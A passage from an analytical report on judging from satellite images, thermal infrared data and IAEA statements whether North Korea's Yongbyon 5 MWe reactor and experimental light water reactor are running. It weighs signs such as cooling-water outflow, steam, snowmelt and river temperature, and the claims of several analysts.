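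But there was no steam. After an image from 9 September also showed water but no steam, 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Research Center* (2021) suggested that the reactor might not be generating electricity, in which case its only purpose would be to make plutonium, or that North Korea might have altered the generator hall so that it no longer released visible plumes. The channel had no water in it on 1 October, but the water was back on 2 October. An image from 23 November finally showed steam from the generator hall, with water still running into the channel, and 38 North concluded that at least one generator was working.

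The November image makes it unlikely that the hall had been modified, since it could still release a plume. The image also strengthens the earlier interpretation that the reactor had restarted. From August to October there had been little evidence besides water, which a long test of the rebuilt cooling loop could also have explained. Such a test would not easily explain steam from the same building or the snowmelt on the roofs that winter.

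The number of outlets discharging water has also grown. On 9 December 2024, after a refuelling stop, an image showed water at one of the 5 MWe reactor's outflow points. On 24 December, water was coming from all three, and the ice in front of them had melted noticeably, according to 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025). An analyst who checked only one of the three could wrongly conclude that the reactor had stopped. Radio Free Asia reported that the discharge was still visible in images from January to April 2026.

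### CISAC's study of the ELWR

Analysts saw months of steady outflow at the ELWR but did not conclude that the reactor had started. The fullest account is a study by researchers at Stanford's CISAC, which 38 North published in 2019. They examined more than 170 high-resolution images from August 2012 to November 2019. During that period, the reactor looked complete from outside but showed no definite sign of full operation.

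The researchers' main difficulty was that water at one outlet could come from two sources. In 2013 North Korea laid what CISAC called the secondary discharge line from the turbine building to a point on the bank about 155 metres from the reactor. A waste-water pipe from a nearby support facility ends at the same point. Before the secondary line existed, the researchers had seen small, brief flows there. Those could only have come from the support facility, so water at this point wasn't necessarily connected with the reactor.

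They dealt with this by looking at how often water appeared and how much there was. After the foam of mid-2013, they found outflow at the shared point in only 15 of 115 images up to early 2019. It was never strong, and they attributed most of it to the support facility. Then it appeared in 21 images taken between 22 March and 30 June 2019, and was strong enough to wash away part of the riverside road. They saw no extra activity at the support facility that could explain so much waste water, and concluded "with a measured degree of confidence" that it came from the reactor's secondary line.

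The researchers inferred that the flow at the shared outlet came from operators testing or flushing the cooling or service-water pipes to prepare for a start. They thought it unlikely that the reactor was running or had recently run, because they expected a reactor running at power to release its waste heat through the main outlet, which they placed at the white riverside building near the pumps. They had recently seen no discharge there. The only exception they knew of was a stream between the end of 2017 and early 2018. A UN panel had separately reported hot water in the reactor's drainage channel at least once in 2017. The last comparable flow at the shared outlet had been in 2013, when the pipes were new and the reactor couldn't have been running.

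CISAC's conclusion that the reactor was off in 2019 has held up better than its reasoning about the main outlet. When a very large flow began in October 2023, Lewis and Schmerler traced it to a discharge point about 200 metres downstream of the reactor and 40 metres south of a smaller, older one. If the riverside building is an intake, as Ha and colleagues seem to think, its dryness in 2019 was not evidence that the reactor was off. The evidence for CISAC's conclusion is now the contrast with 2023. The 2019 stream was narrow, had no visible steam above it and came from a secondary line.

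CISAC's images from after June 2019 also show how little it takes to spoil a record. Workers rebuilt the road by 14 July and may have put a culvert under it. From then until November, water stood on the landward side of the road, with no clear flow into the river. The researchers could not tell whether the discharge had stopped, shrunk or gone underground. They raised the possibility that North Korea was hiding it, but ordinary repairs to a washed-out road would have looked the same in the images.

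### Continuous flow, and flow that stops and starts

The evidence from the outflow was much clearer in late 2023. Lewis and Schmerler, then at the Middlebury Institute, found water at the larger discharge point in all 58 images they had from 10 October to 21 December. They also saw steam at the turbine hall and above the water, and concluded that the reactor was likely operating. The IAEA had found a few days earlier that it had probably reached criticality. That winter, Ha and colleagues saw similar vapour and melted ice at the outfall, and less snow on the reactor building and two neighbouring buildings than on the surrounding roofs.

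After that the flow stopped and started, and analysts disagreed about what this meant. Water was absent in April 2024, returned, stopped again in August and came back in mid-November. 38 North has treated these interruptions as a sign of testing, which might be expected with North Korea's first light water reactor. Its *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (November 2025) still described the ELWR as undergoing pre-operational testing, before start-up with nuclear fuel. The IAEA, using much the same imagery, judged that the reactor had operated for about 70 per cent of the year to August 2025.

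The gaps in the flow don't show whether the plant has fuel. The 5 MWe reactor also stops often, and nobody takes that as a sign that it has no fuel. The warm discharge, the vapour and the long stretches of steady flow between the gaps support the IAEA's reading that the plant is fuelled. It would be odd to pump that much water through it for most of two years if it had no fuel.

Published summaries can also get dates wrong. The same November report from 38 North lists November 2024 to April 2025 as a period without flow, but an earlier 38 North report shows water leaving the ELWR on 9 and 24 December 2024. The November report probably mixed up periods of flow with periods of stoppage, and anyone who used its dates to count running days would miss several months.

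### Pumps, dams, trucks and gas

Analysts back up the four main signs with things that a reactor needs but that don't prove it is running, most importantly the pump houses and the dam. In 2018, 38 North took the new dam as a sign that the operators wanted to run the reactors more continuously. 38 North also reported that workers were adding earth along the dam in May 2021 to repair storm damage. The 5 MWe reactor restarted about six weeks later. The repair is consistent with a plan to restart, but workers would probably have repaired the dam anyway.

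A broken dam doesn't reliably indicate a shutdown. Floods breached the dam at Yongbyon in July and August 2025, and workers didn't build a temporary earth levee until mid- to late September. The 5 MWe reactor kept discharging water, and 38 North thought the flooding hadn't interrupted operations. But the ELWR's outflow disappeared after 8 August. A water shortage could explain why the larger ELWR stopped and the 5 MWe reactor didn't, though there is no direct evidence for this.

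Vehicles are an even weaker sign. Ha and colleagues found at least one around the ELWR in most images from October 2023 to February 2024, with three or more on the day the large discharge was first visible and consistently from mid-January. People had also cleared snow from the connecting roads. This shows that staff were busy, as they would be during a test, a repair or normal running. At the 5 MWe reactor, 38 North saw regular traffic throughout the idle years from 2018 to 2021 and attributed it to maintenance or preparations for a restart. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Research Center* (2022) lists light traffic among the signs that the same reactor was running.

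Carbon dioxide deliveries should be a more specific sign of operation, because the operators of the 5 MWe reactor have to replace coolant that leaks out. But deliveries are hard to recognise from above. In February 2018 two large open-bed trucks stood behind the reactor, one with what looked like a blue tarpaulin in its bed, and similar trucks had appeared there in 2015 and 2016. 38 North thought they might be bringing carbon dioxide or fresh fuel, or taking contaminated equipment away. A month later there were at least three large trucks, two of them carrying tanks, cylinders or casks, and the possible explanations again ranged from maintenance to moving spent fuel. In early October 2021, when the reactor was probably running, 38 North had seen no gas deliveries. Trucks come and go between images, so not seeing a delivery is hardly evidence that the reactor is off.

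### Both reactors on 5 December 2025

An image from 5 December 2025 shows both reactors with snow on the ground. At the 5 MWe reactor, water was pouring from the outfall and steam was rising from the turbine building. At the ELWR, water was also flowing out, snow had melted around the discharge point, and there was light melting on the turbine building's roof. Burkhard and Bridges concluded that both reactors showed signs of operation. The ELWR's outflow had been absent since August when it reappeared on 13 November. It then stopped for several days before becoming consistently visible from 24 November.

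The conclusion that the older reactor was running is sound. The outflow and steam come from different parts of the plant, and the IAEA also placed the reactor in the middle of an irradiation cycle. Burkhard and Bridges don't mention snow melting on its roof. They may have left it out, but a newly insulated roof would also keep its snow while the reactor ran.

It is less clear whether the ELWR was running. Burkhard and Bridges mention no steam there. The reactor may have restarted, but pumps circulating river water ahead of a restart would also explain the outflow and the bare bank, and a heated building would explain the light melting on the roof. Grossi told the IAEA's board in November 2025 that the reactor had likely been shut down since early August, but that doesn't help much, because the steady outflow began only on 24 November. The image can't distinguish a pump test from a running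 reactor because it doesn't show how warm the water is, which is the only difference between them.

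## Thermal infrared images of the river and buildings

A thermal infrared sensor can detect whether the water leaving a reactor is warm, because all surfaces give off more infrared radiation as they get warmer. A satellite can record this radiation by day or night if no cloud is in the way. In *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, Zhang and von Hippel (2000) proposed using commercial satellites to check that states had shut down their plutonium-production reactors. They noted that other researchers had already detected warm discharges into lakes and rivers with the American Landsat-5 satellite.

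Each pixel in the free thermal images covers about 100 metres of ground, far more than the width of the streams that leave Yongbyon's outfalls. These images have given useful evidence about the river on a few dates and poor evidence about the reactor buildings. Finer images exist, but few are public.

### From radiation to temperature

Landsat's thermal sensors record radiation at wavelengths of about 10 to 12 micrometres, where clear air is fairly transparent. The radiation that reaches the satellite is:

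L = τ [ε B(T) + (1 − ε) L↓] + L↑

B(T) is the radiation a perfect emitter at temperature T would give off, and the emissivity, ε, is the fraction of it that the real surface gives off. An opaque surface reflects whatever it doesn't absorb, so it also sends up a share of the radiation arriving from the sky, L↓. The air lets through a fraction τ of the emitted and reflected radiation and adds some of its own, L↑. The satellite measures only L, so an analyst has to estimate ε, L↓, τ and L↑ to find T.

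Water has an emissivity of about 0.99, which makes it one of the easiest surfaces to measure. Soil, concrete and ordinary paint are mostly between 0.9 and 0.97. Clean bare metal can have an emissivity below 0.3, so it mainly reflects the sky, which is very cold at these wavelengths in clear weather. For a surface near 10 °C, an error of 0.01 in the emissivity shifts the calculated temperature by nearly half a degree.

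*Assessing Yongbyon Reactor Operations Using Landsat Thermal Infrared Satellite Imagery* (Ha, Jeong and Koh, 2024) compares four common ways of making the correction. The simplest treats the surface as a perfect emitter and ignores the air, and can be wrong by 6 °C. The best has an error of about 1.1 °C and estimates the effect of the air from two neighbouring wavelength bands, which the air absorbs to different degrees. On 16 May 2024 the four methods gave temperatures up to 3.9 °C apart for the same patch of river at the ELWR's outflow.

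A Landsat temperature is therefore unreliable on its own. Temperature differences within one image are more reliable, because two points a few hundred metres apart lie under the same air and much of the error cancels. The comparison works well only when the two surfaces are alike, such as river water upstream and downstream of an outfall. When an analyst compares a roof with a forest, their different emissivities still cause error.

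Thermal images also depend on the time of day and the season. Landsat passes over Yongbyon in the morning, after the sun has warmed dark roofs and bare ground. At night the land cools faster than the river, so the whole river looks warm against its banks whether or not a reactor is running. In winter, ice forms on the river and low water exposes gravel that the sun can heat.

Clouds make many of the images unusable. For Beyond Parallel's *Yongbyon’s Status during the Trump-Kim Summits*, analysts looked for Landsat images from two seven-month periods in 2018 and 2019 and found usable ones in only eight of the fourteen months.

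### Pixel size

Four kinds of sensor have supplied most of the public thermal images of Yongbyon:

| Sensor | Pixel size | Thermal bands | When it can see Yongbyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 7 (no longer working) | 60 m | One | Morning, every 16 days |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | Two | Morning, every 8 days between them |
| ASTER, on NASA's Terra satellite | 90 m | Five | On request, including at night |
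| SatVu's HotSat satellites | About 3.5 m | One, at shorter wavelengths | On request, day or night |

The British company SatVu has sensors about thirty times as sharp as Landsat's. Its chief executive says in The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026) that Landsat can see a building and SatVu a vehicle. Despite the headline, none of these sensors can see through a wall or a roof, because they measure the temperature of the outer surface. On water, that surface is a skin much less than a millimetre thick, so a thin layer of warm water floating on cold water looks the same as a deep one.

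Suppose a plume of discharged water covers 500 square metres and is 6 °C warmer than the river, roughly the rise that 25 MW of heat would produce in a flow of one cubic metre a second. A Landsat 8 pixel covers 10,000 square metres, so the plume would fill 5 per cent of it. If the rest of the pixel is river water, the plume raises the pixel's average temperature by 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 °C, which is well within the error of even the best method. If the plume is split evenly between two pixels, each warms by only about 0.15 °C. In a SatVu image, the same plume would cover about 40 pixels, and most of them would show the full 6 °C.

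A plume 6 °C warmer than the river has to cover nearly a fifth of a Landsat pixel to raise the pixel's temperature by 1.1 °C. Few pixels on the Kuryong contain only water, because the river is narrow enough that many include part of a bank, which may be warmer than the water by late morning.

Landsat's thermal images are also less detailed than their pixel size suggests. The United States Geological Survey, which distributes them, resamples the 100-metre thermal data to 30-metre pixels. Ha and colleagues averaged three of these smaller pixels at the ELWR's intake and three at its outflow, but each group of three covers only about as much river as one original pixel.

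Ha and colleagues compared the temperatures at the outflow point and the intake in five images from April and May of 2022 to 2024. On the three days without a visible or presumed discharge, the outflow point was 0.45 to 1.40 °C warmer than the intake. On the two days with a discharge, it was 2.19 to 2.79 °C warmer. They cautioned that a difference below 2.2 °C, twice the error of a single reading, might not be meaningful. That limit is probably too strict, since some of the error cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other. But the two days with a discharge were also the latest in the season, 30 April and 16 May, when a stronger sun would have warmed the banks more. The result is in the expected direction, but five images aren't enough to separate the reactor's effect from the season's.

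### The river from 2015 to 2022

38 North's *Checks and Balances* (2016) was the first detailed public comparison of thermal and visible images of Yongbyon. It covered January 2015 to August 2016 and found no unusual heat at either reactor. From visible images of the same period, analysts thought the 5 MWe reactor was idle or running intermittently at low power, and 38 North took the thermal images as support. The support was weak, because a reactor at low power produces a small or barely warm plume, which may not register in a 100-metre pixel.

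38 North found that the Radiochemical Laboratory was about 30 per cent warmer than its surroundings in March 2015 and much warmer still in the spring of 2016, when other evidence pointed to reprocessing. A percentage is an odd way to compare temperatures in Celsius, since it depends on how far the surroundings are above freezing. But 38 North compared the same months of the two years, so the sun was about equally high in both. The laboratory was still warm that August, after the reprocessing had probably finished. 38 North thought this might be due to leftover heat or hot weather.

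*Thermal Imagery Indicates Activity at Yongbyon Nuclear Reprocessing Facilities* (Beyond Parallel, 2021) compares a control image from 8 January 2021 with images from 5 March, 29 March and 14 April. The reprocessing laboratory and its steam plant had warmed noticeably by March, but neither river-cooled reactor stood out in any of the images. These results agree with the IAEA's dates for the reprocessing and for the 5 MWe reactor's restart in July 2021.

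A small foundry near the 5 MWe reactor was also hot, as it had often been over the previous 20 years. The foundry must use far less power than the 25 MWt reactor, but its forges heat the building, while the reactor sends nearly all its heat to the river. A building's temperature is therefore a very poor guide to how much power is used or produced inside it.

Thermal images were most useful in the autumn of 2021, when the water at the 5 MWe reactor's outfall could still have come from a long test of the cooling loop. Beyond Parallel's *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Yongbyon* (2021) examined images from 12 September, 23 October and 16 November, and found water up to 4 °C warmer where the discharge spread into the river. The water was warmest near the mouth of the discharge channel, a pattern that a pump test can't produce.

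The September image is the most convincing. ASTER took it at about half past ten at night, when the sun could not have been warming the banks or the riverbed. The temperature difference within the river is better evidence than the sharp contrast Beyond Parallel pointed to between the cool land and the warmer water, because a river usually looks warmer than its banks at night.

For a whole 100-metre pixel to be 4 °C warmer, water that left the channel 6 °C warmer than the river would have to cover about two-thirds of it. That is possible in the slow water behind the dam, and the discharge may have been more than 6 °C warmer. Beyond Parallel didn't say which date the 4 °C belonged to, so if it came from one of the two daytime images, warm ground could explain some of the difference. Even so, the images make it much more likely that the reactor was already running on 12 September, more than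 two months before steam was visible over its generator hall.

The thermal images from the following winter added less. Beyond Parallel's *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon* (2022) found a semicircle of open water at the discharge on 27 January and 4 February, up to 3 °C warmer than the surrounding frozen river. The surface of river ice can be several degrees below freezing, while open water stays close to or above zero, so the water could be 3 °C warmer than the ice even if it were barely above freezing. The evidence of heat is therefore the open water itself, which visible images can also show. The open area was the same size on both days, although 4 February was 3.5 °C colder.

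The same caution applies to the 6 °C difference that Ha, Hwang and Koh found at the ELWR's outfall on 24 December 2023. If the river upstream was frozen, part of that difference came from comparing water with ice, and less power would be needed to explain it.

### Two years of monthly images

Beyond Parallel's three-part study, *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*, is the longest public test of the method. It compares 29 Landsat 8 and 9 images, taken roughly monthly from January 2022 to March 2024, with what the UN Panel of Experts and others reported about the reactors at the time. The panel monitored sanctions on North Korea until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2024.

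Surface temperatures at Yongbyon vary by tens of degrees over the year, so the analysts normalised each image to make a January reading comparable with a July one. They then looked for places that stood out from the image's average. This removes most of the effect of the season, but the results no longer show differences in degrees, and they depend on what else is in the image. A 2 °C difference may stand out on a uniformly cold day but not on a sunny one, when the temperatures of roofs, fields and forest differ widely.

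The analysts found strong heat patterns at one or both reactors in eight months. In December 2022 and December 2023 the river was also warm at and below the discharge point. In seven other months the patterns were weak even though at least one reactor was running. On 7 February 2023 the 5 MWe reactor had no distinguishable heat pattern, although an image from three days earlier showed water coming out of its pipe. Landsat also couldn't separate the two reactors' discharges, so Beyond Parallel relied on visible images to judge which reactor had warmed the river in December 2023.

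None of the strong patterns came from a time when the reactors were known to be idle. Beyond Parallel concluded that a strong pattern alone would make it reasonable to think that the reactors were likely operating. The study doesn't give enough support for this conclusion, because the 5 MWe reactor ran for most of those two years and the study describes only three images from interruptions. If the eight strong patterns had been distributed at random among the 29 images, there would have been about a 36 per cent chance that none came from an interruption.

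Other images strengthen the case somewhat. The four from early 2021 show no strong pattern over either reactor, and neither do those from the five usable months around the Hanoi summit of February 2019, when both reactors were off. But the analysts knew the reported state of the reactors when they judged the images. A fairer test would be to have someone without that knowledge sort the images.

Exposed riverbed can also cause a false alarm. On 11 January 2022, Beyond Parallel found a concentrated patch of heat in the Kuryong just south of the reactors. The 5 MWe reactor was running, but the analysts attributed the patch to rocks and sand that low water had exposed to the sun. An analyst with only the thermal image could easily have mistaken it for a plume.

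In Daily NK, the remote-sensing specialist and columnist Bruce Songhak Chung concluded from the image of 7 February 2023 that the 5 MWe reactor was running. He put the reactor at −3 °C and the area around it at −4 or −5 °C. Beyond Parallel saw nothing distinguishable in a Landsat 8 image of the same date. Chung was probably right that the reactor was running, but a difference of one or two degrees was not good evidence, because he gave his method an error of 3 °C.

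Warm weather causes larger mistakes. On 16 May 2024 Chung found the Radiochemical Laboratory at 27–28 °C, against an average of 19 °C for the area, and concluded in Daily NK (2024) that the laboratory was probably reprocessing fuel. 38 North objected that the roof of the laboratory's steam plant had been removed for repairs and its boilers were being replaced. 38 North had already written that no reprocessing could take place until this work was finished.

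Chung replied in Daily NK (2024) that a North Korean defector had told him such a facility would never stop completely for boiler repairs, and that the laboratory's main power must come from elsewhere. But the laboratory needs steam for its chemical process, which another source of electricity would not supply. Sunlight is a simpler explanation, since the laboratory has a dark roof and stands in a sheltered valley. Beyond Parallel attributed a similar warm patch there on 1 June 2018 mainly to those two features. A dark roof on a sunny May morning will also nearly always be warmer than an average that includes forest and river.

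### SatVu's images of late 2023

SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, worked for only six months in 2023, but these included the weeks when the ELWR was starting up. SatVu's *Use case* (2024) describes four images. The first, from 28 October, showed little heat where the company would have expected it at an operating site. Haze made the 17 November image hard to read. By 23 November warm water was coming from the southern outfall, at the ELWR, and on 6 December it was also coming from the 5 MWe reactor's northern outfall. These images could separate the two reactors' discharges, which Landsat could not.

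SatVu's October thermal image can't settle when the ELWR started. Lewis and Schmerler list two visible images from 28 October, and both show water coming out of the ELWR. If that water was cold, the operators were only running the pumps, and the reactor began producing substantial heat some time in the next four weeks. But SatVu reported little heat anywhere on the site that day, although the 5 MWe reactor had probably restarted after its stop in early October. Either the older reactor was in one of its short stops, or the thermal image was poor and may have missed warm water from the ELWR.

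38 North's *North Korea's Pursuit of an ELWR* (2024) used the same images. It found that the ELWR's discharge was warmer and larger than the 5 MWe reactor's, but that the ELWR's dome and turbine hall were much cooler than the older reactor's buildings. Apart from the river, the only clear heat on the ELWR's side of the site came from what looked like its electrical switchyard. 38 North thought the reactor was either running at low power or still in testing. If it was in testing, a temporary oil heater might be warming the water, and the switchyard might be bringing in power for the tests.

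The discharge is evidence against the heater explanation. The ELWR takes in water downstream of the older reactor, and on 6 December the 5 MWe reactor's plume reached what may be the ELWR's main intake. That would warm the ELWR's outflow, but not above the temperature of the 5 MWe reactor's discharge, so the ELWR must have been adding heat to produce a warmer plume. If the 5 MWe reactor was releasing about 20 MW into the river and the ELWR's plume really was warmer and larger, the ELWR was probably releasing at least as much. A 20 MW oil heater would burn about 40 tonnes of fuel a day, and an electric one would need four times the 5 MWe reactor's nominal electrical output.

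This estimate is uncertain because 38 North judged the plume's size from its area, which doesn't measure its depth, and because the older reactor may have been running below 25 MWt. But a running reactor explains the discharge better than a heater does.

The cool dome is weak evidence of low power. Operators of a pressurised-water reactor normally cool the air inside the containment to protect the equipment, even at full power, so little heat should reach the outer surface. 38 North, however, doubted that the containment, a shell about 0.9 metres thick, could hide much of the reactor's heat. The 5 MWe reactor has no such shell. The cool turbine hall is more informative, since it suggests that the ELWR was generating little or no electricity at the time.

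HotSat-1 failed long before the ELWR's outflow returned in November 2025. In early 2026 Chung took melted snow and ice near both pump stations as confirmation that both reactors were running, but Grossi later put the ELWR's restart at the end of April. If Grossi was right, that winter's flow was probably river water pumped through an idle plant, and one sharp thermal image of the outfall could have shown this.

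SatVu launched its next satellite, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026, and it became operational on 29 June, according to SlashGear's *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns*. It records mid-wave infrared, which has shorter wavelengths than Landsat's thermal bands. Reflected sunlight can contaminate its daytime images, so night images should be the most useful for Yongbyon.

### Did new cladding hide the 5 MWe reactor's heat?

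38 North's *Quick Take* (2025) reported that the renovation of the 5 MWe reactor that year had cleared years of rust and soil from the building and given the support buildings around it new roofs. Chung then found that the building looked cold in Landsat images while the reactor was running. He set out the claim in Daily NK in late 2025 and repeated it with two winter images in Daily NK (2026):

| Date | Reactor building | Surroundings | River |
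|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025, before the work | 22 to 23 °C | Average 19 °C | Not given |
| 3 November 2025 | 3 to 4 °C | Warmer on average than the building | 8 °C at the outflow |
| 21 December 2025 | −5 to −6 °C | −2 to −7 °C | 0 to −1 °C |
| 22 January 2026 | −14 to −15 °C | Average −11 °C, lowest −17 °C | Not given |

Chung concluded that North Korea had probably fitted thermal cladding, a layer of insulation such as urethane foam, to the walls and roof. He suggested in the first article that the aim was to evade infrared surveillance, but left the motive open in the second because insulation also saves energy.

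There is little doubt that the reactor was running, given the steam on 5 December and the water and foam that visible images show at its outfall on 3 November. A running reactor without a warm building is less strange than Chung suggested when he called it "highly irregular". Beyond Parallel had found weak thermal patterns or none in about eight of the months from 2022 to 2024, when the old roof was still in place, and no strong pattern in March or April 2018. The new feature seems to be that the building is consistently colder than its surroundings.

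Insulation alone doesn't easily explain why the reactor building looks colder than its surroundings in a morning image. It can stop the reactor's heat from reaching the roof, but the roof should then look like that of any unheated building, and Chung points out that buildings normally absorb sunlight and look warmer than the land around them by day. To look colder, the building's surface must also absorb less sunlight than before or give off less infrared radiation.

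Bright paint could make the buildings look cooler in a thermal image. Chung describes the new walls and roofs as brightly coloured, where the old ones were dark with rust and dirt. A clear morning in early November might bring 500 watts of sunlight per square metre. If the new surfaces reflect an extra 40 per cent of it, each square metre absorbs 200 watts less. Over 2,000 square metres of roof, an assumed area for the reactor building and its neighbours, that is 400 kW. This would lower the average temperature of a 100-metre pixel by nearly 3 °C, if the surface loses about 15 watts per square metre for each degree above the air. The reactor would have to leak about 400 kW through its walls and roof, or 1.6 per cent of its heat, to warm the pixel by the same amount. If it did leak that much, the paint would cool the pixel about as much as perfect insulation would.

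A bare metal roof could make a pixel appear colder than it is. If a roof at 10 °C has an emissivity of 0.3 and reflects a cold, clear sky, a temperature calculated as if it were an ordinary surface would be nearly 40 °C too low. Such a roof covering 1,000 square metres, a tenth of a pixel, would lower the pixel's reading by about 3 °C. But ordinary paint has a high emissivity whatever its colour, so this explanation works only if some of the new roofing is bare metal or has a metallic coating. The usual ways of calculating surface temperature would probably miss such a change, because they estimate emissivity from how much vegetation a pixel contains.

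The pixels are also too large to show whether the cold surface belongs to the reactor building. A 100-metre pixel over the reactor includes yards, roads and other roofs, several of them also new. In December and January, when the sun is low, the tall reactor building shades part of the ground. The shadow could lower all the winter readings, but it can't explain why the readings changed after the renovation, since it fell there in earlier winters too.

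North Korea may well have also insulated the building when it replaced the roof, since the country is short of energy. Snow would help test this, because it covers paint and metal alike. 38 North saw snow melting on the old roof in January 2025. If snow stays on the new roof while the reactor is running and melts on heated buildings nearby, insulation is the likely reason. A SatVu image taken on a clear, dry night could distinguish between the remaining possibilities, because the roof would fill many pixels and the sun would no longer matter. Bare metal would look far colder than all the painted roofs around it, while an insulated, painted roof would look much like the roof of an unheated shed.

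The warm outflow is more dependable evidence than the building's temperature, and it remained visible whatever North Korea did to the building. On 3 November the outflow was 4 or 5 °C warmer than the building. Cladding can hide only the small part of the reactor's heat that leaks through the walls and roof. To disguise the rest, the operators would have to dilute the warm water with more river water before releasing it, or release it under the surface, where it could cool before a satellite could detect it.

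## Inspectors and official assessments as a check on the method

The surest way to test whether analysts interpret the signs at Yongbyon correctly is to compare their judgements with what someone at the reactor knows. Outsiders have rarely been able to do this, though inspectors, a few invited visitors and North Korea's own announcements made some checks possible between 2003 and 2009. Since then, the nearest substitute has been assessments by the IAEA and governments.

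### The cooling-tower plume, 2003 to 2008

When the inspectors left at the end of 2002, the 5 MWe reactor had been idle for more than eight years. North Korea soon restarted it, as US officials reported in late February 2003. For the next four years, outsiders monitored the reactor mainly by watching the white plume over its cooling tower.

The plume had a great advantage over water at an outfall because it took a lot of heat to produce. A day after a shutdown, the fuel's 110 kW of decay heat could evaporate only about 50 grams of water a second, compared with about 10 kg a second at full power. The plume was also large and always rose from the same spot, so it could be visible in images too coarse to show a stream on the riverbank.

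Warm weather could hide the plume, though. At 50 per cent humidity, a cubic metre of air can take up about 2.4 grams more water vapour at 0 °C and about 11.5 grams more at 25 °C. Ignoring the plume's own warmth, ten kilograms of vapour a second must mix with about 4,000 cubic metres of air a second to disappear at 0 °C, but with fewer than 900 at 25 °C. A missing plume was therefore good evidence in January that the reactor was off or at low power, but much weaker evidence in July.

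In January 2004 North Korea let Siegfried Hecker into the control room of the 5 MWe reactor. The instruments indicated that the reactor was running, and steam was rising from the cooling tower. He was there for only a day and saw only what his hosts chose to show him. Even so, his visit is the best check of the plume against a running reactor since the inspectors left.

In April 2005 the plume disappeared, and outsiders inferred that the reactor had stopped. On 11 May North Korea announced that it had finished removing 8,000 fuel rods. Its officials later told Hecker that they had stopped the reactor at the end of March and restarted it with new fuel in June. North Korea had reason to exaggerate how much plutonium it had, so its statements are not proof. But the outsiders had reached their conclusion before the announcement, and the announcement was consistent with it.

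IAEA inspectors returned in July 2007 and verified that the reactor was off. This was the firmest check on the reactor's status, but it was the weakest test of whether a shutdown could be inferred from images of the plume, because North Korea had already announced it.

North Korea blew up the cooling tower in front of foreign television crews on 27 June 2008. The operators had already stripped out its interior as one of the agreed steps to disable the reactor. Outsiders lost the sign of reactor operation they had been best able to check. The outfalls they have watched since 2013 came into use more than four years after the last inspectors left, so no inspector has compared the water there with the state of either reactor.

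### How the IAEA words its findings

The IAEA's wording depends on what it can see. It describes construction without hedging because satellites can photograph it. In its 2024 report, it said that a new annex at Kangson, an enrichment site near Pyongyang, was "externally complete" by early April. Grossi used the same term in November 2026 for an extension of an enrichment facility at Yongbyon, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

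For anything that happens inside a building, the IAEA reports "indications", and often adds that they are "consistent with" some activity. That phrase means the activity would explain the observation, but other explanations are possible. When the agency called the 2023 operation of the reprocessing laboratory's steam plant consistent with "waste treatment or maintenance activity", it did not choose between the two. "Indicative" is a stronger word, and "likely" means the agency thinks one explanation is more probable than the others.

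The agency is cautious partly because it lacks access, and also because its findings can have serious consequences for a state. When its board reported North Korea's non-compliance to the UN Security Council in 1993, it could rely on inspections. An accusation based only on satellite images would be much easier to dispute.

The agency's wording isn't always so careful. In June 2024 Grossi described intermittent cooling-water discharge that was consistent with the ELWR's operation, according to UN News' *Iran’s uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access* (2024). In its written report that August, the agency stated outright that the reactor "has operated intermittently" since mid-April. The agency may have gained confidence from further images, but it did not say so. In Seoul in April 2026, Grossi said that the agency had "been able to confirm" a rapid increase in operations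 at the Yongbyon reactor, according to Euronews (2026), although the agency says in its reports that it can't confirm this without access.

The agency also describes shutdowns more directly than operation. It reported "indications" that the 5 MWe reactor was operating but wrote that it "observed" periods of shutdown. Shutdowns also have to be inferred from satellite images, which can only show that water, steam or some other sign of operation has disappeared.

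### How the IAEA judged that the ELWR had started

The IAEA had seen water run through the ELWR's cooling system before 2023 without concluding that the reactor had started. In March 2021, Grossi told the board about tests of the system in late 2020 and described them as part of continuing work inside the plant, according to Yoo's article *IAEA* in the South Korean newspaper Asia Economy.

The flow that began in mid-October 2023 was strong and, the agency later said, almost continuous until mid-March 2024. On 22 November Grossi told the board that the flow, together with more activity at and near the reactor, was consistent with commissioning, the stage in which operators test a new plant and gradually bring it into use. He did not yet say that a chain reaction had begun.

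On 21 December he said that more recent observations indicated the discharge was warm, which the IAEA called "indicative" of the reactor having reached criticality. He did not explain in the statement how the agency knew the water was warm. In its report the following August, the agency explained that it had seen ice melting in the river and steam over the outflow during a cold spell in mid-December.

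Neither sign is conclusive. Vapour can form over water barely above freezing if the air is at least about ten degrees colder, and a strong current can break up ice. But SatVu's thermal images, which don't depend on ice or vapour, had already shown warm water leaving the ELWR's outfall on 23 November and 6 December. The agency has not said whether it also used thermal images.

The agency's inference is also stronger because the reactor was new. Fresh uranium fuel gives off almost no heat until a chain reaction starts, so the ELWR had no decay heat from earlier running to warm the river. The heat could have come only from the chain reaction or from machinery such as pumps and heaters, and the machinery could hardly have produced so large a plume.

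The ELWR must have reached criticality before it discharged warm water. Operators normally bring a new reactor to criticality at far below one per cent of full power, to measure how the core behaves before they raise the power. At 100 kW, a thousandth of its nominal output, the ELWR would warm a flow of one cubic metre a second by about 0.02 °C, which no satellite could detect. If SatVu's image of 23 November shows reactor heat, the ELWR reached criticality before that date, but nobody outside North Korea can say how long before. The mid-December date marks when the IAEA had evidence of substantial heat.

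According to the agency, the reactor then stopped for about 30 days from mid-March 2024 and ran intermittently from mid-April. In August, the agency still described it as being in commissioning.

### Counting stops at the 5 MWe reactor

The IAEA counted eleven short stops at the 5 MWe reactor between August 2023 and August 2024. An analyst with one usable image a week would catch a three-day stop only three times in seven, and at that rate eleven observed stops would imply about 26 real ones. The agency therefore either had images several times a week for most of the year or missed many stops. It probably missed some in any case, because summers there are cloudy.

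The count could also be too high. If the agency relied on the outflow, it may have counted the reactor as stopped on days when the water left by another outlet or flowed too thinly to see, as may have happened on 1 October 2021. A stop of a few days is more convincing if the water disappears from all the outlets and the steam stops too, but the agency doesn't publish which signs it used for each stop.

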